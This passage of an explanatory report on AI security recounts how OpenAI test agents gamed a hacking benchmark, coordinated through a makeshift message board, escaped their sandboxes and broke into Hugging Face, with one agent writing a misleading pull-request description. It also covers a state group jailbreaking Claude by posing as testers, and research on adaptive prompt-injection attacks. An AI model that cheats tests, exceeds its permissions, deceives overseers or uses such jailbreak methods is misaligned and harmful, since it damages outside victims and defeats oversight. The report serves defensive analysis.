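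In the published accounts, the attackers used an employee's login and a supplier, and none of the accounts mentions pickle, Ray or a container escape. Criminals prefer whatever works, which may not be the clever flaws that researchers like to publish, so the list of documented weaknesses in AI software is a poor guide to which ones companies should fix first.

### Why the flaws recur and which fixes are cheap

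Much AI software began as research code. A scientist running an experiment on a closed university cluster doesn't need a login, and using pickle saves her time. If the experiment succeeds, companies adopt the code within months because it makes their models run faster. Oligo's researchers think programmers copy unsafe code because AI projects compete on speed and the documentation seldom warns them. They add that chatbots trained on the same public code suggest the same unsafe patterns.

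When software is assumed to run on a private network, its developers and its users can each rely on the other for security. Ray's maintainers expected administrators to isolate their clusters, and administrators could reasonably expect software that runs arbitrary programs to ask for a password. The maintainers had a reason not to require one, since a login is a nuisance on a large cluster, where every machine needs the token, and it does little good on a network that is already well protected. But with thousands of users, some will always skip the instructions, and their security then depends on the default setting. Ray's maintainers didn't plan a login by default for everyone until about three years after the flaw was first publicly recorded.

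The easiest fix is to keep internal services off the internet. An administrator can usually do this with a firewall rule or one setting that makes a program accept connections only from its own machine. Anyscale offers a free tool that checks whether a Ray cluster is reachable from outside. The next step is to require logins, but Ray's tokens never expire and travel unencrypted unless the administrator adds encryption, so the cluster still needs to be isolated. Developers can also refuse pickle files from outside, which takes little work beyond converting the files to another format.

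Spending limits are just as easy to set. Suppose Larch normally spends $150 a day on an outside model and caps the key at $300. A thief can then cost it $150 to $300 a day, compared with the $100,000 that Google's investigators saw. The cap will occasionally cut off real customers on a busy day, so Larch should also set an alert somewhat below it. If each project has its own key, Larch can cancel one without stopping everything else. OpenCode's attackers found keys in a system that was due for closure, and deleting them earlier would have cost nothing.

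Suppliers are harder to control. Larch can ask a company like Fireworks where it keeps customers' data and who hosts its development machines, but it can rarely check the answers. Larch has more control over what data it sends. Notion had removed authors' names from the records it passed on, so the thieves could not connect most of the conversations they stole to anyone.

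## What happens when AI agents carry out the attack?

Every attack described so far began with a person who wanted something from the victim, even where AI did much of the work. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of an attempt to cheat on the test.

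Both companies published detailed accounts, and OpenAI let two outside groups examine the agents' records: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 of these records, including the reasoning the models write out before they act.

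Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically.

### A test with impossible tasks

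In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must write a working exploit. To prove that the exploit works, the agent must retrieve a flag, a secret string of characters that the program protects. It may use only the vulnerability named in the task. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. For the test, it also switched off the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most its models could do.

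Some tasks have no solution, because nobody can reach the flag through the named vulnerability. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had not been solved by any model.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard problems and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with the filters on. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the exercise to access the original, copied it and received a reward.

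The agents worked in separate sandboxes, but they all downloaded software packages from the same internal store. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could see the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent had never been solved by any model.

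*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher on the team, reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked for every task, by figuring out how ExploitGym generates its flags. They could have submitted the flags and passed, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper, and their reasoning shows that they expected an automatic grader to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

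### From the message board to Hugging Face's clusters

The agents reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day in the package store, which could fetch files from outside. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without a login. This gave them a machine outside OpenAI where they could run programs and send web requests freely. Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform.

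The agents had found a dataset hosted on Hugging Face with records of an AI model taking a similar hacking test. Hugging Face's engineers, who saw the agents' commands, concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they mainly wanted clues about the grader. METR's explanation is more convincing, because the agents could already produce the flags and many had concluded that their own task had no proper solution. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

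On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The tokens let agents upload datasets. To show dataset previews, Hugging Face's servers have to open files made by strangers. Shortly before 05:00 UTC on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a server return some of its own files, which contained credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems.

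About eleven hours later, another agent used a second flaw to run commands on a server. The flaw was that the software reading a dataset's settings treated part of them as instructions, much as Python does when it loads a pickle file. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets. The hijacked workers fetched commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and uploaded the results there, so the agents did not have to contact them directly.

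The agents then gathered credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network, its code repositories and its staff messaging system. OpenAI says they went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. On 13 July they opened a draft pull request in a private repository, as Hacktron did at OpenAI later that month, and triggered the repository's build pipeline. The change never reached a release. An agent had given the change a misleading description, which Greenblatt counts among the most serious attempts to deceive people that the investigators found.

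Agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. It also says it found no tampering with its public models or packages. The agents' narrow aim probably limited the damage. A spy with the same access would have had reason to look at everything else, and a saboteur could have tried to alter models that other companies download.

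### What the published numbers count

Accounts of the attack differ on its size and length, mostly because they measure different parts of it. In its first notice, Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 recorded events. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which lists about 17,600 actions between early on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July.

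That is about four and a half days, but the agents spent the first two preparing outside Hugging Face. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying they were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. This fits the time METR gives for the first successful malicious dataset. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of the actions, or 44 per cent, took place on Saturday 11 July.

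Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs on the hijacked Modal machine, so the total leaves out most of what the agents did inside OpenAI. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files there. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started, about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face could not see the board, and its timeline describes the attacker as a single agent.

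Agents joined quickly once the first uploads had worked. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90 per cent took part. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They joined because the results might help with the cheating and because other agents had asked.

A person issuing one command a minute for eight hours a day would need more than seven working weeks to issue 17,600 commands. A skilled intruder would need far fewer, since the agents often repeated each other's work. The total is therefore a better measure of how much the agents could try in a few days than of how hard Hugging Face was to break into.

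### How Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack

Hugging Face also used AI to detect the attack. Its systems produce far more security alerts than its staff can read, so a language model sorts them and looks for connections. Hugging Face says it discovered the intrusion through several signals that the model had linked. The company cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July and asked Modal to shut them out of the hijacked application.

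The agents had done most of their work over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. Hugging Face was also lucky that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on Sunday, according to METR. METR does not know why, but thinks something outside the agents ended their runs. The attack had already slowed down a lot by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out, so nobody knows how far it would have gone if all of them had kept running.

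The company then had to find out what the agents had taken. Its staff first gave the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. A filter cannot easily distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, because both may send such commands.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines so that they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to anyone else. The model helped them put the events in order, list the credentials that the agents had touched, separate real damage from decoys, and decipher most of the code that the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face says this work took hours instead of the usual days.

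METR's researchers ran into the same problem at OpenAI, where the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version without the cyber filters. Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare in advance by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Two cases are too few to show whether refusals handicap defenders in general, but this preparation is sensible either way, since an investigator may not want to send an attacker's files to an outside company.

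### The warnings inside OpenAI

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity in its research systems. The next day they found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had kept in an outside storage account. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI thus discovered its role a week after the attack had ended.

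It could have found out much sooner. Agents had been leaving notes for each other in the package store since May. On 26 May some agents used the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and the improvised message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test.

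On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store. Engineers investigated and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline, cancelled credentials and blocked the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood how significant the messages were.

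Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed signals, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats them as the main lesson. They are right that OpenAI did not need a new kind of defence to prevent the attack. Its staff had looked into the alarms its tools raised, but they treated the agents' behaviour as a fault in a test when they should have handled it as an intrusion that might spread.

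The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July they used a publicly known flaw in one machine's operating system, then gained administrator control of a research cluster. METR could not examine this part of the incident because it fell outside the agreed dates, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it. OpenAI says customer data was not affected.

OpenAI's products have more restrictions than the agents had in the test. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the company repeated ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding program it uses for Codex. Attacks on outside systems fell to less than 1 per cent of their previous rate. The result is encouraging for ordinary customers, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model can leave such restrictions out.

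### Espionage with people in charge

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company carrying out permitted tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

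The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into only a few. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, such as looking for vulnerabilities, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from research to a break-in and the choice of what to copy.

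This percentage can understate how much the people mattered. A person may need a few minutes to pick a target that matters to a government, while an agent performs thousands of small actions to get in. Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for the percentage, and there is no standard way to measure it.

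The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed less supervision than GTG-1002's. They picked the target themselves, and they often checked each other's discoveries by reproducing them, which removed some of the errors that GTG-1002's operators had to catch. The two attacks were ten months apart and used different models, but OpenAI's agents also had fewer safeguards to get past and could work in large numbers, so the two cases don't show how much of the difference came from more capable models.

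Tests at Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, have harmed outsiders. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, so OpenAI's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

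### Old weaknesses at a new speed

OpenAI calls the incident "a critical shift in the security landscape" and says the agents defeated "hardened production environments". By contrast, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but "not the moves it makes". It says that once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials.

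The details mostly support the SANS reading. OpenAI had given many test runs the same credential for the package store. People had left working Hugging Face tokens in public, and an application at Modal had no login. Hugging Face's dataset workers, which open files from strangers, held credentials that could be used to reach the rest of its systems. A competent human intruder would have looked for the same weaknesses, and "hardened" overstates how well these systems were protected.

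Ordinary criminals usually lack zero-days (previously unknown flaws), but the agents found and exploited at least three in the package store between late June and mid-July. Human specialists find such flaws too, but their time is expensive, so an attacker would normally save a zero-day for a valuable target. These agents used theirs to get better marks in a test. If zero-days become this cheap to find, companies will be less able to assume that obscure internal software is too much trouble to attack.

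The agents also worked differently because there were so many of them. When one found a flaw, hundreds could start using it within hours. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others. They did not get bored or need time off. OpenAI found that an agent was more likely to join the message board the longer it was allowed to work.

The agents still never found a general way to fool the grader, which was their original purpose, at least during the days METR examined. METR could not tell how much their cooperation had helped or distracted them. They got in each other's way, and some broke their own sandboxes. A group with a clearer goal and a person to correct its mistakes might do more damage with fewer agents.

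Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, America's main law against hacking. He compares the incident with the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. Robert Morris, who wrote the worm, said he had not meant to cause damage, but a court convicted him because he had meant to enter other people's computers. Prosecutors would find it harder to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. Ignoring warnings looks more like recklessness, which may not be enough under that law.

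For defenders, the agents' speed matters most. Hugging Face shut them out after about two and a half days, whereas Mandiant's clients took a median of 14 days to detect an intruder in 2025. But the agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from one worker to administrator-level access. A company facing such an attacker cannot wait over a weekend for an analyst to respond, so it needs systems that automatically cut off a suspicious machine or credential, even though they will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

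Limiting what each machine can reach gives people more time to respond. If Hugging Face's dataset workers had run in isolation with no credentials for other systems, the malicious datasets would have given the agents access to a few machines with little on them. The agents would have needed another flaw to get further.

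## Can a model's own safeguards stop a skilled attacker?

OpenAI had switched off its filters for the test that led its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack doesn't show how well a model's safeguards work when all of them are on. Those safeguards have to guard against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### Why a patch cannot remove the weakness

Like Ines's coding agent, Larch's chatbot receives instructions and documents as one stream of tokens, from which it predicts the next one. If Larch puts labels around a contract, the labels are only more tokens in that stream. The model has learned from examples to treat labelled text differently, but nothing forces it to do so every time.

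Engineers have solved a similar problem before. Many early websites pasted visitors' text straight into commands written in SQL, a database language, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could change what the command did. The lasting fix was to set the command's structure first and add the visitor's text afterwards, so the database can never read that text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, notes that such attacks are now rare, but only after a decade of break-ins.

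*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the same fault to telephone networks that carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Callers could forge the tones until the phone companies moved them to a separate channel. The SQL fix works because SQL has a strict grammar, which lets a program separate commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and users often want a model to follow directions in a document, such as instructions for filling in a form.

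A language model follows planted instructions because it is built to follow instructions. A programmer can't fix this by correcting particular lines of code, as with an ordinary bug. The developer can train the model to resist one attack, but an attacker can keep rewording that attack. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

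Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, although he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One of his readers objected that prevention may be impossible only for models that read everything as a single stream of tokens. The objection is fair, since a model built differently might keep instructions separate from other text.

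Even that model would be open to jailbreaks, because a user is entitled to give it instructions. A person or an automated system would still have to judge whether the request should be carried out.

### Attackers who adapt

Besides training the model, developers use filters. These are usually smaller models that read the main model's inputs or outputs and block anything that looks dangerous.

The easiest way to test a model's safeguards is to try a fixed list of known attacks, but developers may have designed them with those attacks in mind. An adaptive attacker studies the safeguards and changes the attack until it works.

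*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Their automated attacks tried a text on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better text. In one version, a language model wrote the texts and learned from the scores. In another, a program kept the most promising texts and varied them. A third used the defended model's internal calculations to work out which changes would help. More than 500 people also tried to beat defences by hand in an online competition.

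Most of the defences had success rates near zero in their designers' own tests. The adaptive attacks did far better:

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful wording of the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
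| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76–95% |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. As few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks got past this defence, but the researchers' search found texts that presented the attacker's task as a necessary part of the user's.

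MELON checks for planted instructions by running each task twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from planted text. The attack search got past this check 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know about it, and 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked.

Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like routine office notices. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary work. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

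These attackers had some advantages that a criminal might lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated search had access to each filter's confidence score. The researchers also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. But the people in the competition had only limited information, and on a selection of tasks that they and the automated search both attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent and the people, taken together, in all of them. One person working alone would presumably have succeeded in fewer.

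### How well the 2026 models resist prompt injection

Most of the 12 defences were research projects, whereas large developers combine several safeguards and keep improving them. Anthropic published the following results in July 2026 in the system card, or accompanying report, for its new model Claude Opus 5. The attackers had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario and 10 at each browser scenario. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

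| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer's screen | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

(All these results are for models set to reason at length before acting.)

This is a large improvement between two models from the same company. The zero in the last row comes from a setting called auto mode, which combines filters on the text that reaches the model with a filter on the actions it tries to take. An attack has to get past both, so if each missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, one in a hundred would get through. The real rate could be higher, because text that makes a harmful action look routine may get past both.

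Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real use, attacks that succeed about 2 per cent of the time could still fail in all of them. Anthropic does not report whether the people who wrote the browser attacks could adapt them to auto mode. In the coding test, the attacking program had practised on earlier models, and Anthropic reused its attacks on Opus 5. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself would probably do better.

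Anthropic also compared its models with other companies' on 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, had collected them in a public competition with help from the British and American governments' AI institutes. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The list of attacks was again fixed, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a determined attacker could do.

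Live contests avoid that problem. In one run by Gray Swan, expert attackers competed for prizes for a week without knowing which model they faced. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that 0.19 per cent of attacks worked on Sonnet 5 and on Opus 4.8, compared with 3.08 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 6.66 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. But each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, whereas a criminal who finds a text that works can keep using it.

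The measured success rate depends heavily on the test. On coding tasks, 0.41 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in the contest, compared with 7.03 per cent of the automated attacker's attempts. When Anthropic published the July figures, it had not yet held a contest in which people attacked Opus 5 live.

### The price of a jailbreak

Jailbreaks are also getting harder, at least for the best-protected models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort it needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. Still, the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. In February 2026 it described an automated method that produces jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

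The effort needed to jailbreak a model depends on where its developer has invested in safeguards. For one model, Davies puts the time at about five hours for requests that could help someone misuse biology, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. His data show hardly any link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, so an attacker may find a capable model with weak safeguards.

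*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI's researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every field, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

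These prices are based on an attacker who puts in little effort. An expert who learns from each result could find many more jailbreaks for some models. Although $14,000 is a lot for a hobbyist, it is very little for a state or a criminal group that expects a large ransom.

CybersecAsia reports that researchers at Amazon had already jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that American export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw it for a time. Anthropic brought it back with a new filter that the company says blocks that jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases.

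### What repeated attempts do to a small percentage

A safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of attacks can still fail, because an attacker can usually try again. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1 per cent success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser agent and describes this as a meaningful risk.

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, this chance is 63 per cent after 100 tries and 95 per cent after 300.

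In practice, the success rate often rises more slowly with repeated tries than it would if each try were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack succeeded against an older model 4.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 38 per cent in ten independent tries and 99 per cent in 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. In Opus 5's coding test, 200 independent tries per scenario, each with a 0.56 per cent chance of success, would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13.

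The attempts are not independent here, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work on half of a company's assistants and work 2 per cent of the time on the other half. The average is still 1 per cent, but an attacker who makes 100 tries against one assistant chosen at random has only a 43 per cent chance of breaking in, and more tries can never raise that above 50 per cent. The owner of a weak assistant, however, faces an 87 per cent chance of a break-in after 100 tries, and an attacker who can choose among victims will look for the weak ones.

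An attacker who learns from his earlier tries is more likely to succeed. If each of his first 50 tries has a 1 per cent chance of working, and what he learns raises that to 5 per cent for each of the next 50, his chance of at least one success is 95 per cent. It would be 63 per cent if he learned nothing.

Developers can limit the number of tries by banning accounts. Suppose Larch detects one failed try in twenty and bans the account each time. An attacker with a single account has about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding before he is banned. With ten accounts, he has about an 84 per cent chance, even if he learns nothing from his failed tries. Bans therefore work only if new accounts are hard to get, but thieves already sell access through stolen keys.

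Rate limits mainly slow an attacker down. At ten tries a day, 300 tries take a month, which gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker and improve the filter. Making jailbreaks harder has a similar effect, because an attacker can make fewer serious tries if each one takes an expert several hours.

Bans and rate limits do little against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the victim's assistant. He can put his text on a web page and wait for assistants to read it. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This reasoning applies well to a law firm's in-house assistant, but less well to a popular coding agent, which the attacker can install and practise on privately. He can then publish only the text that worked, and it may work against many users at once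 because they all run the same model.

Defenders can still look for signs that an attacker is practicing on their systems. David C recommends recording the actions an assistant tries and fails to take, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Some designs apply the principle of least privilege inside the assistant to limit what the model can do if planted text deceives it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that most of these designs divide the work between a privileged agent, which chooses the actions, and a quarantined one, which handles untrusted text.

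Suppose a lawyer asks her assistant to find a hearing date in an email from the other side and add it to her calendar. The privileged agent reads only her request and plans three steps: open the email, extract the date and enter it in the calendar. The quarantined agent reads the email but cannot act, and the software accepts nothing from it except a date. A hidden order in the email to forward the client's files may completely deceive the quarantined agent, but no step in the plan forwards anything. The sender can still make the assistant enter a wrong date, so the lawyer has to check important facts herself.

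Many tasks need rules loose enough to let an AI assistant use text from strangers. For example, a user might ask it to send a document to an address given in a stranger's email. CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes the plan from the user's request and controls how untrusted data can affect that plan. FIDES, from Microsoft, labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. Software with such rules could refuse to send a confidential file to an address that came from outside.

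*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that such guarantees depend on rules someone has to specify in advance. If Larch's rules let the assistant send files to anyone in the address book, they will not stop an attacker whose address is already there.

These designs also make assistants less useful. A coding agent fixing a bug often cannot plan its next step until it has read the error message. With the data-tracking defence that Choi and colleagues tested, the agent failed at most of its ordinary tasks.

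David C recommends a simpler rule that came out of an online discussion. When a model reads something from another person, its permissions should drop to that person's. An agent reviewing a stranger's pull request could then do only what the stranger could, so the stranger would gain nothing by deceiving it. The rule is easy to apply to an agent that only writes comments, but it would stop an assistant from reading a customer's email and then updating the customer's account.

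None of this stops a jailbreak in which the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. A plan made in advance can't separate the harmful request from the rest of the conversation, because that request comes from the user. The developer can still make such answers harder to get, or give its most capable models only to people it has vetted.

Training and filters reliably make attacks harder, and the best now make them much harder. That is enough when a single success does limited damage, such as making a support chatbot say something rude, but not when one success would expose every client's files. In that case, Larch should use ordinary software to make the leak impossible, by giving the assistant no access to the files or no way to send anything out. If Larch can do neither, David C advises that the job may not be suitable for a language model.

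Ordinary software can fail too. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a zero-day in the package store, but an engineer could find and patch that flaw.

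## What does the history of antivirus software teach about AI defences?

In October 2025 OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that technology, society and ways of reducing the risk would again have to develop together. Antivirus companies have decades of experience with attackers who keep changing their attacks. But scanning was only part of what limited the damage from viruses, and some of the reasons it worked do not apply to language models.

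### How viruses and scanners changed each other

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. When someone runs an infected program, the virus usually runs first, infects more files and then lets the original program continue, so the user may notice nothing. Nachenberg (1997), who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, describes the early history in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*. By November 1996 there were more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, then a common operating system on PCs.

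The first viruses made exact copies of themselves, so an analyst with one sample could pick out a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy and, with luck, in no other program. Scanners searched every program for these sequences, called signatures, but missed any virus that no analyst had seen yet. Searching whole files was slow on the computers of the time, so scanners began to check only the places where viruses usually attached themselves.

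Virus writers responded by encrypting most of the virus with a different key for each infection. Only the short routine that decrypted it stayed the same, so scanners searched for that. These routines often had only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and the shorter a signature is, the more likely a harmless program is to contain it. Symantec reduced the false alarms by adding a second check, in which the scanner tried to decrypt the suspicious file to confirm that it contained a virus.

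Polymorphic viruses then removed the last fixed part, the decryption routine, by carrying a generator that wrote a new one for every infection. Some generators could produce billions of billions of billions of versions. At first, analysts wrote a separate program to recognise each generator's typical output. This took a lot of skilled work and slowed the scanner down. It also caused false alarms, because many legitimate programs contained similar code.

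Scanners also began using heuristics, which are general rules about suspicious features. A program might score points for decrypting part of itself or for writing to other programs, and the scanner would block it if its score passed a set limit. Such rules can catch a virus that nobody has seen before. However, installers and compression tools do some of the same things, so lowering the limit to catch more viruses also blocks more legitimate software.

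A better way to detect polymorphic viruses took advantage of their need to decrypt themselves before they could do anything. The scanner ran the suspect program in a simulated computer, where it could do no harm, and waited for the virus to decrypt itself in the simulated memory. The scanner could then search that memory for an ordinary signature. Nachenberg says that writing a polymorphic virus could take weeks or months, while an analyst using this method could add detection for it in minutes or hours.

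The scanner still needed a limit on how long to run each program. Five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but few users would wait that long. If the scanner stopped after a few instructions, a virus could escape detection by starting with instructions that did nothing.

With behaviour monitoring, an antivirus program watches other programs as they run on the user's own computer and might stop one that suddenly encrypts hundreds of documents. This needs no signature, but some damage may occur before the antivirus program reacts, and a backup program can look much like ransomware. Malware can also hide its behaviour during tests. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes malware that looks for signs of an analyst's virtual machine, such as an unusually small hard disk, and stays harmless if it finds them.

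According to Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, most modern detection products use machine learning. A program learns from many examples what attacks tend to look like, so a person doesn't have to write each rule. It recognises variations better than a signature can, but often misses attacks unlike those it learned from. Retraining it can also cause false alarms on material that the previous version accepted. Swanda and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Cisco, therefore test each new version in the background before it can block anything.

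### What Cohen proved

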